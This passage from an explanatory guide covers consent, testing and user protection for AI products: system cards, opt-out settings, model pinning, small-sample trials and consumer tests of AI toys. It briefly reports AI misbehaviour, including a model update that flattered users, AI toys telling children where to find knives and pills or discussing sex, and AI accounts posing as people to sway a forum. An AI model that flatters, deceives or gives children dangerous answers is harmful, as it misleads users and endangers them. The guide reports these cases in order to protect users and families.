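Asking for detailed consent to every A/B test would be excessive. Vogt, Heck and colleagues point out in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that ethics boards customarily waive consent for low-risk medical trials that would otherwise be impracticable. An American bill, the DETOUR Act, would have required notice and consent for any "behavioral or psychological experiment" on an online service's users, including A/B tests, according to *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024). It did not become law. A better rule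 would require more specific consent as the risk rises. Agreeing to a service's general terms would be enough for a test of a button's design. For a new model that has passed its tests, users would have a standing choice about whether to take part, and anything that could seriously injure someone would require their specific consent.

### People who cannot agree

A 12-year-old can't give valid consent to a risky experiment, and a company often doesn't know that a user is 12. Facebook's researchers said people qualified for their experiment if they viewed the site in English, at a time when Facebook accepted users as young as 13. In medical research, a parent normally gives permission and the child, if old enough, must also agree.

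Excluding children from tests creates another problem. Drug companies long avoided testing medicines on children, so doctors had to guess at doses. In 2003 the United States began requiring studies in children for many new drugs. If the chatbot's makers test it only with adults, the first child to ask it how many tablets to take becomes the test subject. The makers should start with invented conversations in the language children use and have paediatricians grade them. They should involve real children only after the system has a good record with adults, and only with the parents' permission.

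Third parties usually can't consent because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Sometimes researchers could ask for consent but choose not to. University of Zurich researchers secretly had AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit debating forum, and stopped after moderators and users objected. Some of the accounts posed as professionals or as people with experience of trauma. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the posts, suggests that such experiments can harm a community as well as its members. Consent from the people who received replies would not have covered other people who read the forum believing its members were human.

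A company should have less freedom to put people at risk when it can't ask them first, and somebody accountable to those people should decide whether the test goes ahead. California does something like this for self-driving cars. A company needs a state permit to test them on public roads, must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and must report any collision within ten days. Pedestrians still have no say in the test, but a public agency oversees it and there is a source of compensation if a car hits them.

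## How users can avoid being test subjects

In most countries, companies don't need a permit to try a new chatbot on the public, so users mostly have to protect themselves. A patient who asks a medical chatbot about painkillers can't tell whether she is one of the first people to use a new version. She can reduce the chance of being one, and her clinic can do much more to reduce it.

### Labels and waiting

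Companies often label unfinished features "preview", "beta" or "experimental". A user who doesn't want to help test them can switch them off, or use them only for things that don't matter. She loses little by doing this, but it protects her only from the features a company chose to label. OpenAI, for example, released its GPT-4o update as an ordinary improvement, though the update made the model flatter its users.

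Waiting would have worked better in that case, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Outside test results can take longer; AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks after the launch. For questions about health, money or the law, waiting a month seems reasonable. Waiting doesn't protect users from faults they can't see, such as the sepsis alarm's missed cases, and it works only because other people use the new model first. Many apps also replace the old model without asking, although some let users choose an earlier one from a menu.

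Checking an answer before acting on it helps with both old and new models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns users not to rely on its assistant for diagnosis, treatment, or legal or financial advice. Few people will follow that warning completely, so a workable compromise is to ask a pharmacist or another suitable person whenever a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Reading a system card in ten minutes

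Users can find most of what they need in a long system card, such as Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by searching for a few keywords.

She could spend the first two minutes checking the version. Most people get Fable, so the hacking scores for Mythos don't apply to them. Anthropic has released Fable 5.2 since then, so someone using Fable today should open the November card instead.

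The user spends the next three minutes looking for outside testers. Searching for "external" and "third party" leads to METR, which had ten working days and inside information. That was good access by the standards of 2026, but METR was testing how much the model could speed up AI research, so its work is no evidence about painkillers.

Then she can spend three minutes searching the card for failures, using terms like "limitation" and "inconclusive". In this card she will find several, including the guessed dose figures and the inconclusive manipulation test. A card that listed no failures would be less reassuring, because every model has some.

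In the last two minutes, she searches for what she plans to use the system for. She will find the HealthBench scores under "health". She now knows that the developer tested medical answers and that METR tested something else. She can't tell in ten minutes whether the tests were any good, but she has learned enough to know she should check a dose with a pharmacist.

Many products have no card. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model, the card for that model describes a different system, and the user has to ask the start-up what it tested. If the start-up can't answer, she should assume it tested very little.

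### Refusing training does not mean refusing tests

Most of the main AI assistants let users choose whether the company may train future models on their conversations. Opting out protects users' privacy, but the company can still give them an unchecked model or put them in an A/B test. When Copilot users opt out of training, Microsoft says it may still use their conversations for other product improvements, advertising and security.

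The settings below apply to personal accounts and are described in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* and help pages from Microsoft and Google.

| Assistant | What to switch off | What continues or changes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings > Data controls > Improve the model for everyone | Voice and the coding tool Codex have separate settings |
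| Gemini | Settings & help > Activity > Keep Activity | People may still review chats for safety; Gemini loses its links to Gmail, Maps and other apps |
| Claude | Settings > Privacy > Help improve our AI models | Training already under way still includes old chats; Anthropic may use flagged chats for safety work |
| Copilot | Privacy > Training on conversation activity, and Training on voice conversations | Microsoft may use chats for other improvements |

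The ChatGPT setting is on by default, and so is Gemini's for adults. Companies can also change their defaults. Wheeler (2025) explains in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that Anthropic used to train on chats only if users agreed, but since September 2025 it has done so unless they refuse. These settings are worth checking once or twice a year.

For a single private question, a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude, is easier. The companies don't train on these chats, though OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days and Google keeps them for 72 hours. Other companies offer less control. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that Meta has no opt-out for people's posts, only a form for objecting, and that Meta may refuse.

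### What clinics, schools and employers can do

An organisation can often refuse silent updates by pinning its model, which means staying on a dated version. Developers sell businesses access to these versions, and a clinic that chooses one can usually keep it until the developer retires it. If the clinic buys its chatbot from a vendor, the contract should require the vendor to pin the model and freeze the chatbot's instructions and filters, because a change of instructions alone was enough to make Grok praise Hitler.

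Pinning a version also blocks fixes, and a clinic that never updates can end up like the hospitals that kept Epic's old sepsis model. The clinic should still pin a version, but schedule a test of the newest one, perhaps every three months, and switch if it is better.

The clinic should also ask for full audit reports in the contract, because a vendor's summary may not mention that the auditor examined a different use of the product, as happened with HireVue. It should ask for 30 days' notice of any material change, a chance to test the new version before using it with patients, and the option to return to the old one. The vendor could release urgent safety repairs immediately, with notice the same day. A hospital group may well get these terms, but a clinic with three doctors probably won't unless it buys together with others.

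Schools and employers can run similar checks. A school could try a tutoring chatbot on last year's homework questions and on questions a 12-year-old might ask but shouldn't get a full answer to. It could then keep the same version through the exam term. An employer could run hiring software on past applicants and compare selection rates between groups for each job, since opposite biases in different jobs can cancel out in an overall figure.

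### Sixty past cases

Suppose the clinic takes 60 consecutive questions that patients phoned in last year, removes the names and puts them to the chatbot. Two doctors grade the chatbot's answers and the ones nurses gave at the time, without knowing which are which. They find no serious error in the chatbot's answers.

The clinic can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate of serious errors is probably below 3/60, or about 5%, and only for questions like these. If patients send 200 questions a week, as many as ten could still get answers with serious errors.

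Sixty cases are enough to expose a terrible chatbot. One that makes a serious error in a tenth of its answers would almost never get through. But one that errs once in 50 answers would get through fairly often:

(1 − 0.02)^60 ≈ 0.30

The trial therefore gives good reason to reject a chatbot that fails it, but only weak reason to trust one that passes. If the doctors had found one serious error, the upper limit would have risen to about 8%, but they would have learned more from the error itself. If it concerned a child's dose, the clinic could have kept children's questions with the nurses and looked for similar errors elsewhere.

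Next, the clinic can let the chatbot draft answers that nobody sends, while the nurses work as before. After 300 drafts without a serious error, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors falls to about 1%. At 200 questions a week, collecting those drafts takes about ten days, plus the doctors' time for grading. The clinic should also keep the original 60 questions and run them again after every change. If staff use those questions to adjust the chatbot's instructions, they need new questions for the next test.

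### Tests of AI toys

Families can't run trials like this on every product, but consumer groups can do some of the testing for them. The best record so far is for toys with chatbots inside. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four of these toys. One, the Robot MINI, couldn't hold an internet connection long enough to test. The researchers asked the other three about dangerous objects and adult subjects, tried to end conversations, and checked the privacy features and parental controls.

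Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, did worst. With its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, it said where knives, pills, matches and plastic bags are usually found. When owners switched it to a model from Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. Combs (2025) reports that it also discussed sex in conversations that lasted more than ten minutes. OpenAI barred children under 13 from ChatGPT and told its customers to keep minors safe, but it let toymakers build on its models. Murray and colleagues call AI toys "more like an experiment on our kids".

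OpenAI quickly suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), and FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys while it carried out a safety audit.

Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes the results of PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys. FoloToy's Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo, which makes a talking bunny for children as young as 3, had also promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after bad results in 2025, but its bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. Ropet's robotic pet took photos despite a "Minor Mode" that was supposed to prevent it. Without a second round of tests, parents would have had no way to know whether FoloToy's or Alilo's fixes had worked.

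Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Common Sense Media, which reviews media for families, tested three toys for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and judged 27% of their outputs unsuitable for children. Common Sense Media (2026) advises parents not to give AI toys to children aged 5 or under, and to be extremely careful with children up to 12.

These tests show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they fail with real children. The testers were adults trying to get unsafe answers, and Murray and colleagues note that the toys' answers varied from one conversation to the next. Still, a child may talk to a toy for hours, and in 2026 the two worst toys became less reliable as conversations went on. A parent who wants to test a toy first should therefore talk to it for at least half an hour before asking about something dangerous, such as where to find knives.

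The tests have also changed what shops sell. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon then removed dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). eBay had not followed by early December, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). PIRG's tests achieved more than most individual complaints could, but families had already bought the toys being tested.

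### Certificates and marks

A certification mark on a toy's box may not cover what the toy says to children. Miko, whose robot for children aged 5 to 10 was among the toys Amazon removed, told Giella that it was "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified". COPPA is the US law on collecting children's data online, so that part of the mark concerns privacy. In PIRG's 2025 tests, the Miko 3 robot, set for a 5-year-old, said where to find matches and plastic bags. A privacy check would not test for such answers. PIRG found improvements in 2026, and its tests are better evidence about the robot's answers than the mark is.

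Businesses more often see ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which concern a company's procedures, and SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines controls such as those protecting customers' data. Neither has to include a test of a chatbot's answers, so the AIUC scheme, with its quarterly technical tests, is more relevant to how a product behaves. In Europe, high-risk AI systems will eventually carry the CE mark, but for most uses it will mean that the provider checked its own product.

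A company that wants a certificate normally pays for it and can usually choose the assessor. A buyer can ask for the page that defines the certificate's scope. If that page doesn't name the product, or if nobody tested the product's answers, the certificate is evidence of little more than an organised company.

Retailers have started to approve products too. Amazon requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys, and Walmart says it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Unlike a seal, a retailer can keep a product away from millions of families. But retailers also profit from sales. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay told Giella that it was unclear how Amazon would decide which toys to approve.

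### Reporting a fault

Clicking the thumbs-down button to report a bad answer can override a user's privacy settings. OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with the feedback, even when Keep Activity is off. It has people review them and keeps them for up to three years. Anthropic keeps feedback and the related data for five years, according to its page *How long do you store my data?*.

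A patient who has told a chatbot about her illness can rate an answer without sharing that conversation. She can open a new chat, ask the same question with invented details and rate the answer there. On Gemini, she should first wait a day after the private conversation.

Reporting a bad answer with the chatbot's feedback button may lead to a correction, but the user will probably never find out. For a serious fault, she should also write to the company and to whoever provided the chatbot, such as her clinic. A useful report includes the exact question and answer, the date, the app and the model's name. The clinic should keep a list of these reports, because a single complaint might seem like bad luck, but three similar ones in a month are a reason to investigate.

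Users can also report problems to public agencies. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission takes reports about toys, sends them to the manufacturer and publishes many of them. But it can't automatically order a recall, and Murray and colleagues note that nearly all recalls are voluntary. The FDA accepts reports about medical devices, but a general-purpose chatbot may not count as one. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents with frontier models, but one dangerous answer about painkillers would not qualify. When no agency is clearly responsible, it may be most useful to tell a consumer group or a journalist.

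### Where private choices stop helping

Most of these precautions take time and some knowledge, and the people at greatest risk often have the least of both. Someone asking an AI about their fever at two in the morning won't read its system card first. People also click past labels, as they do with terms of service. Even a careful user of a consumer app can't refuse an update she doesn't know about, and a job applicant can't choose the employer's software.

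A user's choices also can't protect everyone around her. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a Curio rocket and the Ropet pet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. A family may refuse to buy either toy, but their daughter can still be recorded at a friend's house. Starting January 1, 2027, California will ban for four years the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16. New York's five-year sales ban, for toys intended for children 12 and under, starts on February 22. Neither ban will remove the toys that families already own.
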